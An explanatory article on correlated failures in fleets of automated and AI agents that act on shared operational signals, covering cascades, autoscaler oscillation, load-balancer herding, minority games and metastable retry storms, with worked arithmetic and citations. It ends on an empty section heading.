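# Correlated failures when many automated agents respond to the same operational signals

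## Automated operations and the meaning of correlated failure

Automated programs help run computer systems, power grids and vehicle fleets by watching readings of the system's state and acting on them without waiting for a person. These readings, called operational signals, include alerts, error rates and the frequency of a power grid. A program that acts on such signals is an agent, and a set of agents working on the same or connected systems is a fleet. A correlated response occurs when many agents take the same or similar action at about the same time because they share a signal, a rule or a model. Together, these actions can do more damage than the fault that prompted them. Correlated responses can occur without artificial intelligence, but they are now a concern for language models too, which have begun to take over some of the work of repairing live systems.

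### One service and its operating loop

An online shop's checkout service might run on ten servers, the computers that answer requests from customers' browsers. A load balancer spreads the requests evenly across them. Every few seconds it sends each server a health check, a small test request, and stops routing customers to any server that fails several checks in a row. If a whole site goes down, failover moves the work to a standby site. Autoscaling adds servers when load rises past a set level and removes them when load drops. When a request fails or takes too long, the program that sent it often sends it again, which is called a retry.

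Suppose a website runs on ten servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second. On a normal day, 600 requests arrive each second, or 60 per server, and a page loads in a fifth of a second. When a sale starts, traffic rises to 980 requests a second, or 98 per server. Queues form, and response time climbs past one second, the threshold an engineer set months ago, which triggers an alert. A responder looks at the graphs, finds that traffic is up and nothing is broken, and adds five servers. Load falls to about 65 requests a second per server, response time drops back below the threshold, and the alert clears.

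In the operating loop, a metric crosses a threshold, an alert fires, a responder diagnoses the problem and acts, and the metric changes again. Engineers call this automated remediation when software carries out the repair. The loop is a feedback loop because the action changes the reading that prompted it. With one responder, the next reading shows whether the repair worked. That reading is much less informative when fifty responders act on the same metric, because each sees the combined effect of all fifty actions and has no easy way to separate out its own.

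The responder may be a person, a fixed script or an AI agent. An on-call engineer can respond in almost any way, such as deciding that the alert is false, phoning the database team, or waiting ten minutes in case the spike passes. But an engineer takes time to respond, especially at night.

A fixed script can't choose its response, because its author decided in advance what it would do. For example, it might add five servers whenever response time stays above one second for five minutes. The script runs within seconds and does the same thing every time, even when extra servers can't fix the cause of the slowness.

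An AI agent, in which a language model makes the decision, falls somewhere between the two. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes how such an agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model does the planning. Surrounding software, called the harness, turns the model's output into real commands and can hold a command back until a person approves it. An AI agent can therefore read logs, form a theory about the cause of a problem and choose a remedy that nobody wrote down beforehand, but only with the tools and permissions its operator has granted.

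AI agents now investigate production alerts, and some also act on them. Reid and colleagues list Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which works across an organisation's infrastructure, and a trial at the Australian telecoms company Telstra in which agents detect an unplanned outage and shift critical network applications to healthy hardware. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes a newer product from the company NeuBird, in which an agent serves as incident commander, the role that directs the response to an outage, and brings people in when it needs their judgement. NeuBird's president said that some customers were getting millions of alerts a day when they signed on, and that one ran a 900-person chat channel just to sort incidents. He also said the agent can roll out a security patch in seconds, subject to the customer's approvals and gates, a task that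 used to take one very large technology company a week. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the demand is plausible because nobody can read a million alerts a day.

### Independent failures, common causes, cascades and correlated responses

Suppose each of the ten checkout servers is down 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons such as a dead disk or a bad power supply. These failures are independent, and redundancy handles them well. Two particular servers are down together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, and the chance that all ten are down together is negligible.

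In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because of one shared cause. For example, all ten servers might rely on the same security certificate and fail when it expires. Multiplying their individual failure probabilities then no longer gives the probability that all ten fail together. If shared causes take out the whole group 0.1% of the time, the group is down for nearly nine hours a year, and adding ten more servers with the same certificate does not reduce that.

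A cascade, as reliability engineers normally use the term, spreads step by step, each failure causing the next. For example, ten servers might share 920 requests a second, 92 each. If one crashes, the load balancer divides its requests among the other nine, which now get about 102 each, more than they can handle. When another crashes, the remaining eight get 115 each, and the crashes continue until no servers are left. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a book chapter on the reliability of AI agents, describes a malfunction in one component that triggers unwanted changes in others, like dominoes, and notes that engineers have studied such failures extensively in power grids.

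A correlated response can occur when ten servers each have a watchdog, a small script that restarts its server if responses stay slower than two seconds for thirty seconds. The rule is sensible for the problem its author had in mind, a hung server, because a restart fixes it. But if a backup job slows the servers' shared database for forty seconds, all ten watchdogs reach the thirty-second mark and restart their servers at the same time. Customers then have no checkout for three minutes instead of slow pages for forty seconds.

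One way to tell this from a cascade is to imagine removing the first agent that acted. If the first server in the cascade had not crashed, the rest would have stayed up. But the other nine watchdogs would still restart their servers with one watchdog removed, because none of them was reacting to the others.

The distinction between a correlated response and a common-cause failure is less clear. The slow database and the rule that every watchdog followed can both fairly be called shared causes. But the database alone would have caused forty seconds of slowness, and it was the repairs that caused the outage. This changes where an engineer should look for a fix. The certificate was defective and needed replacing, while each watchdog would have passed any test its author ran on it alone.

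A correlated response can start this way without any agent malfunctioning. It needs a signal that many agents read, a rule that is right when one agent follows it, and agents with no information about what the others are about to do. Xing and Lin write that systems of AI agents in general can produce harmful results as a whole even when each agent behaves as intended, with each acting on local observations and none having a view of the whole system. They add that some of this behaviour appears only at scale, which makes it hard to detect during development. For example, a trial of the watchdog on a single test server would not have revealed the problem.

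Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* also warns that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. Microsoft attributes this to unclear boundaries, overly broad permissions and loosely governed tools. The watchdog had none of those problems, since it had permission to restart only one server and did so once.

A correlated response can then set off an ordinary cascade, in which damage spreads from one component to the next. The ten servers come back with empty caches (local stores of recent answers that save trips to the database), so all ten query the database for everything at once. The database slows again, much more severely. The search and payment services, which had been fine, depend on the same database and start to fail, followed by the services that depend on payments. An engineer who traces the failures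 backwards will find the overloaded database, then the restarts, and finally a routine backup job.

### How OWASP defines cascading failures

The best-known list of risks from AI agents is the Top 10 for agentic applications, which OWASP (2025) published in December and drew up with more than 100 experts and practitioners. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit-led community that publishes free security guidance, and many security teams use its Top 10 lists as a baseline. Entry ASI08, "Cascading Failures", sounds as if it covers correlated failures.

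Descriptions of the entry vary slightly between the people who worked on the list and those who use it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the launch post by the list's leaders, describes false signals that cascade through automated pipelines with escalating impact. The post names a real incident or exploit for six of the ten entries, but not for this one. A month later, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gave a fuller definition on a slide labelled as a release candidate: "A single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents", with chained autonomous actions amplifying the harm. Microsoft likewise describes a single fault propagating across agents, tools and workflows. The trade publication SC Media describes an initial defect that is amplified into system-wide impact, with symptoms that include rapid propagation and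 feedback.

In all of these, an error starts at one point and spreads. In an example Sotiropoulos gives from cyber defence, a detection agent misreads harmless traffic as the start of a coordinated attack. Defence agents downstream treat the alert as authoritative and escalate it through their automated playbooks, shutting down services and isolating networks.

This becomes a correlated response if the alert is true, reporting a real but small attack on one machine, and every defence agent reads it directly from the same feed rather than from another agent. Each agent then isolates its own part of the network, as its playbook prescribes. The organisation goes offline as before, but no agent has produced a bad output, so an investigator looking for the agent where the error started will not find one.

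Sotiropoulos recommends signed messages and mutual authentication to catch agents that impersonate others, but these defences would let every message through in the altered example, because every message is genuine. Sotiropoulos also recommends throttles, rate limits and dividing agents into segments. These would still help, because they limit how much the agents can do at once, whether or not the alert is true.

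A strict reading of ASI08 would exclude the altered example, because the attack on one machine, though a fault of a sort, doesn't pass from agent to agent. A looser reading would probably include it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of incidents that uses the OWASP entries as a searchable index, applies ASI08 whenever a fault propagates beyond its origin "across agents, sessions, workflows, or a fleet". All 451 of its records within OWASP's scope carry at least one code, and 350 carry more than one. None of the other nine entries obviously fits a fleet that overreacts to a true alert, so such an incident would most likely be filed under ASI08, along with incidents in which one agent's error misled the next. The number of ASI08 records is therefore a poor measure of how often correlated responses happen.

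### A taxonomy that separates the two

Reid and colleagues sort the risks of multi-agent systems into three tiers by how much governance the agents share, a distinction that OWASP's entry blurs. In the first tier, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.

In the single-organisation tier, the counterpart of ASI08 is called "cascading reliability failures". One agent produces an erroneous output, and another accepts it as valid input and passes the error on, often with broader consequences at each step. Reid and colleagues state explicitly that a single agent's error starts the chain. They cite an experiment by Barrak on a pipeline of three AI agents (a planner, an executor and a critic). A flawed plan in the first step was the largest single predictor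 of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

The correlated response appears in the tier with several organisations, as a condition and a result. The condition is "correlated decision-making at scale", in which agents that watch the same signals all make the same decision at once without explicit coordination. The result is "destabilising dynamics", in which their combined action disrupts the environment they share. The main example is a market in which one energy retailer cuts its price slightly and a large population of shopping agents switches to it at once. The retailer raises its price in response, the agents all switch to whichever seller is now cheapest, and that seller raises its price too. The cycle can continue even though no agent has made an error.

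This closely resembles the ten watchdogs, except that the agents respond to a price instead of a response time. The taxonomy's placement of it is odd, because nothing in the mechanism requires more than one organisation. A thousand copies of one repair agent in a company's own data centres share a signal, a rule and an environment, probably to a greater degree than participants in a market do. Yet the single-organisation chapter, where the Azure and Telstra repair agents appear, does not list correlated decision-making among its risk factors, though the report says the list is selective. The report comes closest when it notes that one flaw, copied across many instances of an agent, can produce "correlated failures at scale", but that is a common-cause failure, because the agents themselves are defective.

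The placement matters because a company could be exposed to correlated responses without having built what it would call a multi-agent system. Errors can pass from agent to agent only if the agents are connected in some way, whereas a correlated response requires only that they watch the same signal. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial services companies and startups, and found that organisations have many agents but rarely connect them on purpose.

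## Why many identical responses are more dangerous than one

Redundancy protects a service well only if its servers go down independently. Agents that watch the same signal weaken that protection, even if each one acts no more often than before.

### Correlation and the number acting at once

Suppose 100 servers each have a watchdog that has a 10% chance of restarting its server at each check. That rate is high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. On average, ten servers restart at once, and the service keeps working if no more than 25 do. The risk depends on how much that number varies around ten.

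The correlation between two agents' decisions, written ρ (rho), is 0 if the decisions are independent and 1 if the agents always do the same thing. For N agents that each act with probability p, with the same correlation between every pair, the number that act has variance

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the typical distance. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the formula by adding two kinds of term. Each agent contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), which is 0.09 here, so 100 agents contribute 9. Each agent also has a covariance of ρp(1 − p) with each of the other 99, which makes 9,900 further terms. If ρ is 0, those terms are zero and the standard deviation is √9 = 3. If ρ is 0.3, each is 0.027 and together they add about 267, so the variance is about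 276 and the standard deviation about 16.6.

The limit of 25 restarts is 15 above the mean, which is 5 standard deviations for independent watchdogs and 0.9 for correlated ones. Independent watchdogs would exceed the limit about four times in a million checks. For correlated watchdogs, the odds depend on more than the variance, because quite different patterns of behaviour can have the same variance. Suppose each watchdog has a 55% chance of copying a shared signal and otherwise decides independently, and that both the signal and the independent decisions call for a restart 10% of the time. Each watchdog then restarts its server 10% of the time, as before, and ρ is 0.3. But when the shared signal calls for a restart, about 59 servers go down together, so the service fails at one check in ten.

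In the other nine out of ten checks, only four or five servers restart, and their watchdogs act independently. An engineer who measured the correlation during a quiet week would find almost none.

A larger fleet doesn't help much either. With 10,000 independent watchdogs, the mean is 1,000 restarts and the standard deviation is only 30, so a limit of 2,500 is 50 standard deviations above the mean. With ρ at 0.3, the standard deviation is about 1,640, and the limit is still only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. Even a very small correlation matters at this size. A ρ of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3 to 4.2 in the 100-server fleet, but from 30 to about 300 in the 10,000-server fleet.

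Sharing a rule does not by itself create correlation. If a hundred agents each restart with 10% probability, using their own random numbers, their decisions are independent. Mori and Johnson, who also had small groups of language models play a game of this kind, attribute the danger to similar deterministic reasoning about the same recent history.

### Repeated corrections and delay

The variance formula describes a single moment, but agents in an operating loop act repeatedly, and their actions change the reading they respond to next. Suppose a website is 100 servers short, and an autoscaler orders 15% of the shortfall in each round. It orders 15 servers, then 15% of the remaining 85, and so on. If ten autoscalers, perhaps installed by different teams, respond to the same shortfall without accounting for each other, each orders 15 servers in the first round. Together they order 150, which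 is 50 more than the site needs.

If each of N agents corrects a fraction k of the error, the total correction is g = Nk, which engineers call the gain. Here it is 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. Writing x(t) for the shortfall in round t, and d for the number of rounds by which the reading lags, the shortfall follows

x(t + 1) = x(t) − g·x(t − d).

A negative x is a surplus. With no delay, each round multiplies the error by 1 − g, which is 0.85 for one agent and −0.5 for ten. The error shrinks toward zero as long as g is between 0 and 2. Ten agents overshoot, but they get the error below 5 servers in five rounds, whereas one agent takes nineteen. In a test without delay, the fleet would therefore look better than a single agent.

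Real readings lag because new servers take time to start and monitoring systems average measurements over a time window. The table shows the shortfall over time, rounded to whole servers, starting with a sudden loss of 100 servers in round 0.

| Round | One agent, no delay | One agent, one-round delay | Ten agents, no delay | Ten agents, one-round delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
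| 1 | 85 | 100 | −50 | 100 |
| 2 | 72 | 85 | 25 | −50 |
| 3 | 61 | 70 | −13 | −200 |
| 4 | 52 | 57 | 6 | −125 |
| 5 | 44 | 47 | −3 | 175 |
| 6 | 38 | 38 | 2 | 363 |
| 7 | 32 | 31 | −1 | 100 |
| 8 | 27 | 25 | 0 | −444 |

The delay hardly affects a single agent. But when a site is 100 servers short, ten agents together order 150 in round 1, so by round 2 it has 50 too many. Their reading in round 2 still shows the shortfall of 100, so they order another 150, and the surplus reaches 200. They then remove too many servers for the same reason, and by round 6 the site is 363 short, more than three times the original shortfall.

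With a delay of d rounds, the error dies away if and only if g is above 0 and below 2cos(dπ/(2d + 1)). This result has been in the literature since the 1970s, and Matsunaga (1999) restates it in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*. The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round and about 0.62 with two. At 15% each, the site is stable with up to thirteen autoscalers with no delay, six with a one-round delay and four with a two-round delay. At a delay of ten rounds, the limit falls just below 0.15, so even a single autoscaler is unstable.

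Overshoot begins well before instability. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) gives the condition for a response without oscillation, which for a one-round delay is a g of at most 1/4. One autoscaler, at 0.15, meets it. Two, at 0.30, overshoot slightly before they settle, and three to six also overshoot before settling. With seven, g reaches 1.05 and the swings grow.

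One fix is for each agent to divide its correction by the number of agents, so that ten agents split a 15% correction into 1.5% each. This requires knowing how many agents there are, and a team that attaches its own autoscaler to a shared metric may not know how many others have done the same.

### Stale readings and herding

A load balancer decides where to send work. Sending each job to the server with the shortest queue seems sensible, and it works very well when the queue readings are up to date.

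Mitzenmacher (2000), in *How Useful is Old Information?*, modeled jobs arriving at random at a group of servers, each of which finishes one job per unit of time on average. A bulletin board shows the queue at every server but updates only once every T units. Mitzenmacher compared three rules: pick a server at random, pick two or three at random and join the one with the shortest posted queue, or join the shortest posted queue of all. In simulations with 100 servers, joining the shortest posted queue of all was best when the board was always current. With even a small delay, it did worse than choosing at random, especially when the servers were busy.

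Suppose the servers are 90% busy, the board updates every ten units and ten servers currently show as empty. About 900 jobs arrive before the next update. The shortest-queue rule sends all of them to those ten servers, 90 jobs each, although a server can finish only about ten in that time. Most of the other 90 servers run out of work, so they show as empty at the next update and receive all of the next 900 jobs. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour and compares it to a supermarket announcing a newly opened checkout, which often quickly becomes the longest queue. It also occurred in TranSend, a network service that ran on a cluster of computers. Its developers found that queue lengths oscillated rapidly because the system updated its load information periodically.

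With two random picks, a job can reach one of the ten empty servers only if at least one pick is empty, which happens about 19% of the time. Each of the ten then gets about 17 jobs instead of 90. No server can receive more than twice the average flow of jobs, however lightly loaded it looks, because it appears in only a limited share of the random pairs. With three picks the limit is three times the average, which probably explains why two picks did substantially better than three over a wide range of delays, a result Mitzenmacher found surprising.

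Picking two servers at random and sending the job to the one with the shorter posted queue is much faster than choosing a single server at random. At 90% load, a job sent to a random server spends an average of ten units of time in the system. With two picks, it spends 3.2 units if the queue readings are one unit old and 6.7 if they are ten units old. Random choice is better only when the readings are very old, because by then they are nearly meaningless.

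Mitzenmacher also varied the age of the reading from job to job while keeping the average age the same. If every job sees the queues as they were exactly T units ago, the shortest-queue rule sends jobs to the same servers in a herd. If the age is random, jobs that arrive together see different queues and choose different servers, and every rule does far better, including shortest-queue. Some of this improvement comes from jobs that get very fresh readings, but the result also suggests that a good part of the damage comes from every job having the same old reading. Engineers use a similar idea when they add jitter, a random delay, to automated actions.

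*Stochastic Coordination in Heterogeneous Load Balancing Systems* (2021) describes how better information can make performance worse in systems with many load balancers. When their information is highly correlated, the load balancers all identify the same lightly loaded servers at once and send all their incoming work there. Large companies such as Netflix report that they use only limited queue information to avoid this. *Asymptotically Optimal Load Balancing in Large-scale Heterogeneous Systems with Multiple Dispatchers* (2020) found in simulations that load balancers with inaccurate, delayed estimates did much better than ones that all joined the single shortest queue.

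An update interval of a few seconds can be long enough to cause problems. *Network Load Balancing Methods* (2017) examined a system in which joining the shortest queue was worse than choosing at random when updates were four seconds apart. That figure is specific to the system, because the effect depends on how many jobs arrive between updates.

### Actions that pay only if few others take them

A job can save time by joining the shortest queue if few others do the same. Mitzenmacher tested this by having a fraction of jobs follow that rule while the rest joined the shorter of two queues picked at random. With queue readings five units old and 1% of jobs joining the shortest queue, those jobs took 4.7 units on average, against 5.0 for the others. At 5% the advantage had disappeared. At 25% both groups were slower than at 1%, with the shortest-queue jobs taking 7.2 units and the others 5.7,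 and the average over all jobs had risen from 4.9 to 6.1.

The economist W. Brian Arthur described a general version of this problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them turn up. They can't talk to each other, and they know only the attendance in past weeks. Any forecast that everyone shares turns out to be wrong: "If all believe few will go, all will go." The equivalent in operations is a standby site with room for 60 of a company's 100 services. When the main site slows down, moving a service to the standby is a good decision unless most of the other services move too.

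Arthur simulated people who each had a handful of forecasts drawn at random from a pool of several dozen kinds, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and relied on whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance converged to 60 every time, although nobody coordinated it and the weekly numbers kept fluctuating. Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same set of forecasts. If the forecasts' accuracy records were also the same for everyone, they would all rely on the same forecast, and either 100 people or nobody would come each week.

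Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, simplified the bar problem into what physicists now call the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. All the players see the same record of which side won the last M rounds. Each has a few strategies, which are tables that give a choice for every possible record, and uses the one that would have won most often so far. A nearly even split is ideal because it produces the most winners, so large swings in the numbers mean that fewer players win than could have.

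The size of the swings depends on how varied the players' strategies can be. *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) reviews the main result for players with two strategies each. There are 2^M possible records, and the game's behaviour changes when that number is about a third of the number of players. Below this point, in what is called the crowded phase, many players hold identical strategies and move together. The variance then grows with the square of the number of players, and the group does worse than if everyone tossed a coin. The variance formula gives the same growth when ρ stays fixed as N increases. In the game, the correlation arises without being built in, because the players have the same information and too few distinct ways of responding to it.

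The change comes between a memory of five and six rounds for 101 players, and between eight and nine rounds for 1,001 players. A fleet that was varied enough when small can therefore become crowded just by growing.

Near the changeover point, adaptive players produce substantially smaller swings than players who choose at random, so random choice is not always the best a fleet can do.

Challet and Zhang also tried improving the population by selection, regularly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. The swings shrank over time when they changed one strategy in each copy. With only perfect copies, the population eventually consisted of clones of the best player, and they report "tremendous waste". This is close to what a company does when it installs its best repair agent everywhere.

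Shared information can synchronise agents even when it is false. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna replaced the real record of past winners with a random one, and the main results stayed the same as long as every player saw the same record. When each player got a different record, they behaved as if they were choosing at random. *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* later showed that the real record does matter for some settings of the game, mostly in the uncrowded phase, because some histories come up more often than others. In the crowded phase, a false reading that everyone sees synchronises the players about as well as a true one.

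Identical responses from many agents cause trouble when they draw on something shared, such as a database, a standby site or the pool of healthy servers. By contrast, if 100 servers each delete old log files from their own disks at the same moment, each deletion is as useful as it would have been alone.

### How real fleets differ from these models

The models make the agents more alike than most real ones are. The variance formula uses a single ρ for every pair, whereas a real fleet probably contains clusters of near-identical agents, with little correlation between clusters. In the gain model, every agent acts on equally old data. If five of the ten autoscalers instead read the current shortfall and the other five read the previous round's, the swings shrink by about 13% a round rather than growing, even though the total gain is still 1.5. Yeung and Zhang also report that the crowded phase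 of the minority game is less volatile when players choose more randomly or start with stronger preferences between their strategies. But differences between agents only help if they change how the agents respond to the signal. Writing ten autoscalers in ten programming languages doesn't help if they all add 15% on the same reading.

Agents can also take account of each other. Mitzenmacher tested a board that adds each job to a server's posted queue as soon as the job is sent there, rather than at the next update. With many servers and long delays, this did substantially better than two random picks, and TranSend's developers used essentially the same method to stop the oscillations in their system. An autoscaler could similarly count the servers that other autoscalers have ordered but not yet received. This requires a shared record that every agent updates immediately. If agents only guess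 at what the others will do, they face the same problem as the customers of Arthur's bar, who all stay at home if they all expect a crowd.

The gain model lets the fleet remove 600 servers from a site that has 50, but real autoscalers have quotas, and a server count can't fall below zero. Suppose each of the ten autoscalers can add or remove at most five servers per round, with the same one-round delay. The error no longer grows without bound, but it doesn't settle either. After a few rounds, the site swings from 50 servers short to 50 too many and back every six rounds, and it keeps doing so long after the original 100 servers have been replaced.

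## Retry storms and overload that outlasts its cause

The client programs that send requests to a server are much simpler agents than autoscalers, but their retries can cause trouble that lasts as long as the swings of a badly tuned autoscaler group. A retry works well when the first attempt failed by chance, but it adds to the overload when the attempt failed because the server was overloaded. When thousands of clients follow the same retry rule and meet the same slow server, they add to its load at about the same time, which engineers call a retry storm.

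A retry storm can continue for hours after engineers fix what started it. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named the wider pattern metastable failure and illustrated it with simplified versions of failures at Facebook.

### How a retry storm sustains itself

Suppose a server can complete 1,000 requests a second and customers make 400. Each client waits two seconds for an answer, then retries immediately, up to three times, and ignores any answer that arrives late. The server handles requests in order of arrival and can't detect which ones the clients have abandoned. The database behind it freezes for a few seconds, then recovers completely. The table shows how many requests are waiting in the server's queue.

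| Seconds since the freeze began | Three-second freeze | Four-second freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 1,267 | 2,400 |
| 6 | 67 | 2,800 |
| 8 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 64 | 0 | 37,600 |

After a three-second freeze, a new request joins the queue behind 1,600 others and waits 1.6 seconds. That is within the client's limit, so new requests succeed and the queue empties about three seconds later.

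After a four-second freeze, a new request waits 2.4 seconds. Its client has given up by the time the server reaches it, so the server's work is wasted and the client sends the request again. Soon every customer request turns into four attempts, and the server receives 1,600 attempts a second but can complete only 1,000. A minute after the freeze ended, the database is healthy and customer requests amount to 40% of the server's capacity, but the server is fully loaded and has not given any customer a useful answer in that minute.

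In the terms Bronson and colleagues introduced, this server was in a vulnerable state before the freeze. It handled its normal load but couldn't recover from some temporary overloads. A system in a stable state has a low enough load to recover from a temporary overload by itself. The freeze was the trigger, and the retries were the sustaining loop that kept the server in the failed state.

An engineer can end the overload by cutting demand, but the cut has to be large. At 300 customer requests a second, four attempts each still produce 1,200 attempts a second, and the queue keeps growing. At 200, they produce 800, and the queue drains in a little over three minutes. Discarding the queued requests restores normal service in about four seconds, with no cut in demand. New requests and retries together still arrive at 1,600 a second for the next two seconds, but none of them waits longer than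 1.2 seconds, so they all succeed.

### The condition for lasting overload

Let μ be the number of requests a server can complete each second, λ the number that customers make, and r the most retries a client will send for each. If every attempt succeeds, λ attempts arrive per second. If every attempt fails, each request produces 1 + r attempts, so λ(1 + r) arrive. The overload can therefore sustain itself when

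λ(1 + r) > μ,

even though λ is less than μ. With μ at 1,000, r at 3 and λ at 400, the left side is 1,600. Dividing μ by 1 + r gives the boundary between the stable and vulnerable states, which is 250 requests a second here. Between 250 and 1,000, the server copes until something pushes it over.

Charapko (2024) gives an example of a system with a capacity of 1,000 and a normal load of 750. Its stable region ends at 500, which matches the formula if each client retries once. To recover, the operator has to bring the load below 500, which is a third less than the normal load. Restoring normal traffic too early would leave the system overloaded.

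The formula applies when the server wastes time on abandoned requests and its queue can hold more work than it can finish within the clients' time limit. If the server in the example rejected new requests whenever 1,500 were already waiting, and rejecting them took almost no time, accepted requests would wait at most 1.5 seconds, and the server would soon return to giving 1,000 useful answers a second. The inequality therefore gives the loads at which a retry storm could last, but whether one does depends on the queue and the size of the trigger.

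Retries also multiply when several layers of a system retry. Suppose a phone app calls a web server, the web server calls a payment service, and the payment service queries a database. If the app, the web server and the payment service each make up to four attempts, one tap on the screen can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database queries. Each of the three teams may consider its own limit of three retries modest, but a database that can complete 1,000 queries a second would leave the stable region at about 16 taps a second. Each tap produces fewer queries if the inner layers stop work when their caller gives up.

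With three retries and a single layer, staying in the stable region takes more than four times the capacity that normal demand requires. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, explain why operators choose to run in the vulnerable state all the time. If a database can handle 300 requests a second, a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service handle 3,000. But if the cache fails at that load, the database gets ten times the requests it can handle and becomes too slow to provide the answers the cache needs to refill.

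### How common these failures are

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures at companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Spotify. They added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. About 45% of the triggers were engineering errors, such as a faulty configuration change or an unnoticed bug, and load spikes were involved in about 35% of incidents. Operators shed load in more than 55% of cases, and some rebooted servers to clear the queues. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days.

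These percentages cover only outages that were serious enough to be reported publicly and described in enough detail to classify, and Huang and colleagues marked several as only plausibly metastable. The sample can't show what share of all outages are metastable, but it suggests that the share is substantial among the worst, since at least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in a decade were metastable.

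The survey also extended the original framework by recognizing that both the trigger and the loop that follows can either raise load or reduce capacity. In the Twitter case, the loop reduced capacity because overloaded servers spent more of it on garbage collection, the routine clearing of unused memory. Huang and colleagues also found in experiments that vulnerability is a matter of degree, which fits the difference between the three-second and four-second freezes.

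Brooker (2021) recommended the original paper, by Bronson and colleagues, to anyone who builds large distributed systems. But he thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research had known of such problems for years. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the phenomenon is old, but credit Bronson and colleagues with bringing together failures that engineers had been calling persistent congestion, death spirals and other names.

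### Two later models and where they disagree

In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) set out to predict how long recovery takes. In their main example, a server completes an average of ten requests a second and receives 9.5, from clients that wait nine seconds and retry three times. They simulated raising the arrival rate to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returning it to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds later.

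Throttling arrivals to eight a second after the spike let the server recover quickly. The simple inequality would not have predicted this, because 8 × 4 = 32 is more than three times the capacity. A likely explanation is that the queue filled to only about 100 requests, or ten seconds of work, which is barely more than the clients' nine-second limit. Service times vary at random, so some requests finish in time, and each success removes up to three retries. At eight requests a second, these successes are apparently frequent enough to break the loop.

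Their mathematical model tracks how many requests are in the system and how many are waiting to be retried, and gives a probability for each possible next step. Without retries, a full queue empties in a time proportional to its length. With retries, the expected recovery time climbs steeply once the queue has room for more than about 75 requests. They also proved that a full queue in this model always drains eventually. Metastable failure was originally described as a permanent overload, but they describe it as a state that the system will leave, though only after a time far longer than the trigger lasted.

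In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues propose combining models of this kind with simulators and emulated services to find the conditions that make a service vulnerable. Alvaro and colleagues report that at a large cloud company, models with three or fewer servers were enough to reproduce many such problems within hours rather than weeks.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier work describes symptoms. The paper starts with components that each recover from a shock if conditions around them are favorable. A server works through its backlog if arrivals stay below its capacity, and a client's list of unanswered requests shrinks if answers come faster than new requests. Problems arise when the components form a cycle in which each one's attempt to recover can set back the next. The client's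 retries lengthen the server's queue, and the server then spends its time on retries of requests it has already answered, which doesn't shorten the client's list.

They call such a cycle a metastable fault, and they prove that, under their assumptions, every metastable failure requires one. Whether a fault leads to a failure depends on scheduling, meaning the order in which the server takes up work and the timing of the clients' retries. In their simulation, the server can complete 35 requests per step and receives 30, and clients retry every four steps until their requests succeed. The server recovers from a small surge, but a larger one makes the backlog grow without limit.

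The two groups disagree about what a model must include. Models like that of Alvaro and colleagues are memoryless, meaning the next step depends only on the current counts. Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that history matters because it determines the order of work. A queue of 100 fresh requests is as long as a queue of 100 abandoned ones, but only the fresh requests will produce useful answers. Alvaro and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses such detail, and they correct for it by fitting the model to short simulation runs. That may be enough to estimate a recovery time for a known design, but a model that tracks order seems better for comparing designs.

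They also favour different remedies. Alvaro and colleagues analyse throttling, whereas Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer two alternatives to the usual practice of shedding load: having clients wait longer before each new attempt, or having the server take original requests before retries. In the example with the frozen database, taking original requests first would end the jam without reducing demand. The server would promptly answer the 400 new requests a second and have capacity for 600 old ones. This ordering works less well with several layers, because a payment service's first query to the database may belong to the app's fourth attempt, and the database would treat it as new.

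The 2026 definition also covers failures without persistent overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied one at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where the number of active servers kept oscillating. The ten autoscalers that swing between shortage and surplus long after the original loss would probably qualify too, since any one of them would stabilize if it worked alone.

### GitHub, 17 August 2026

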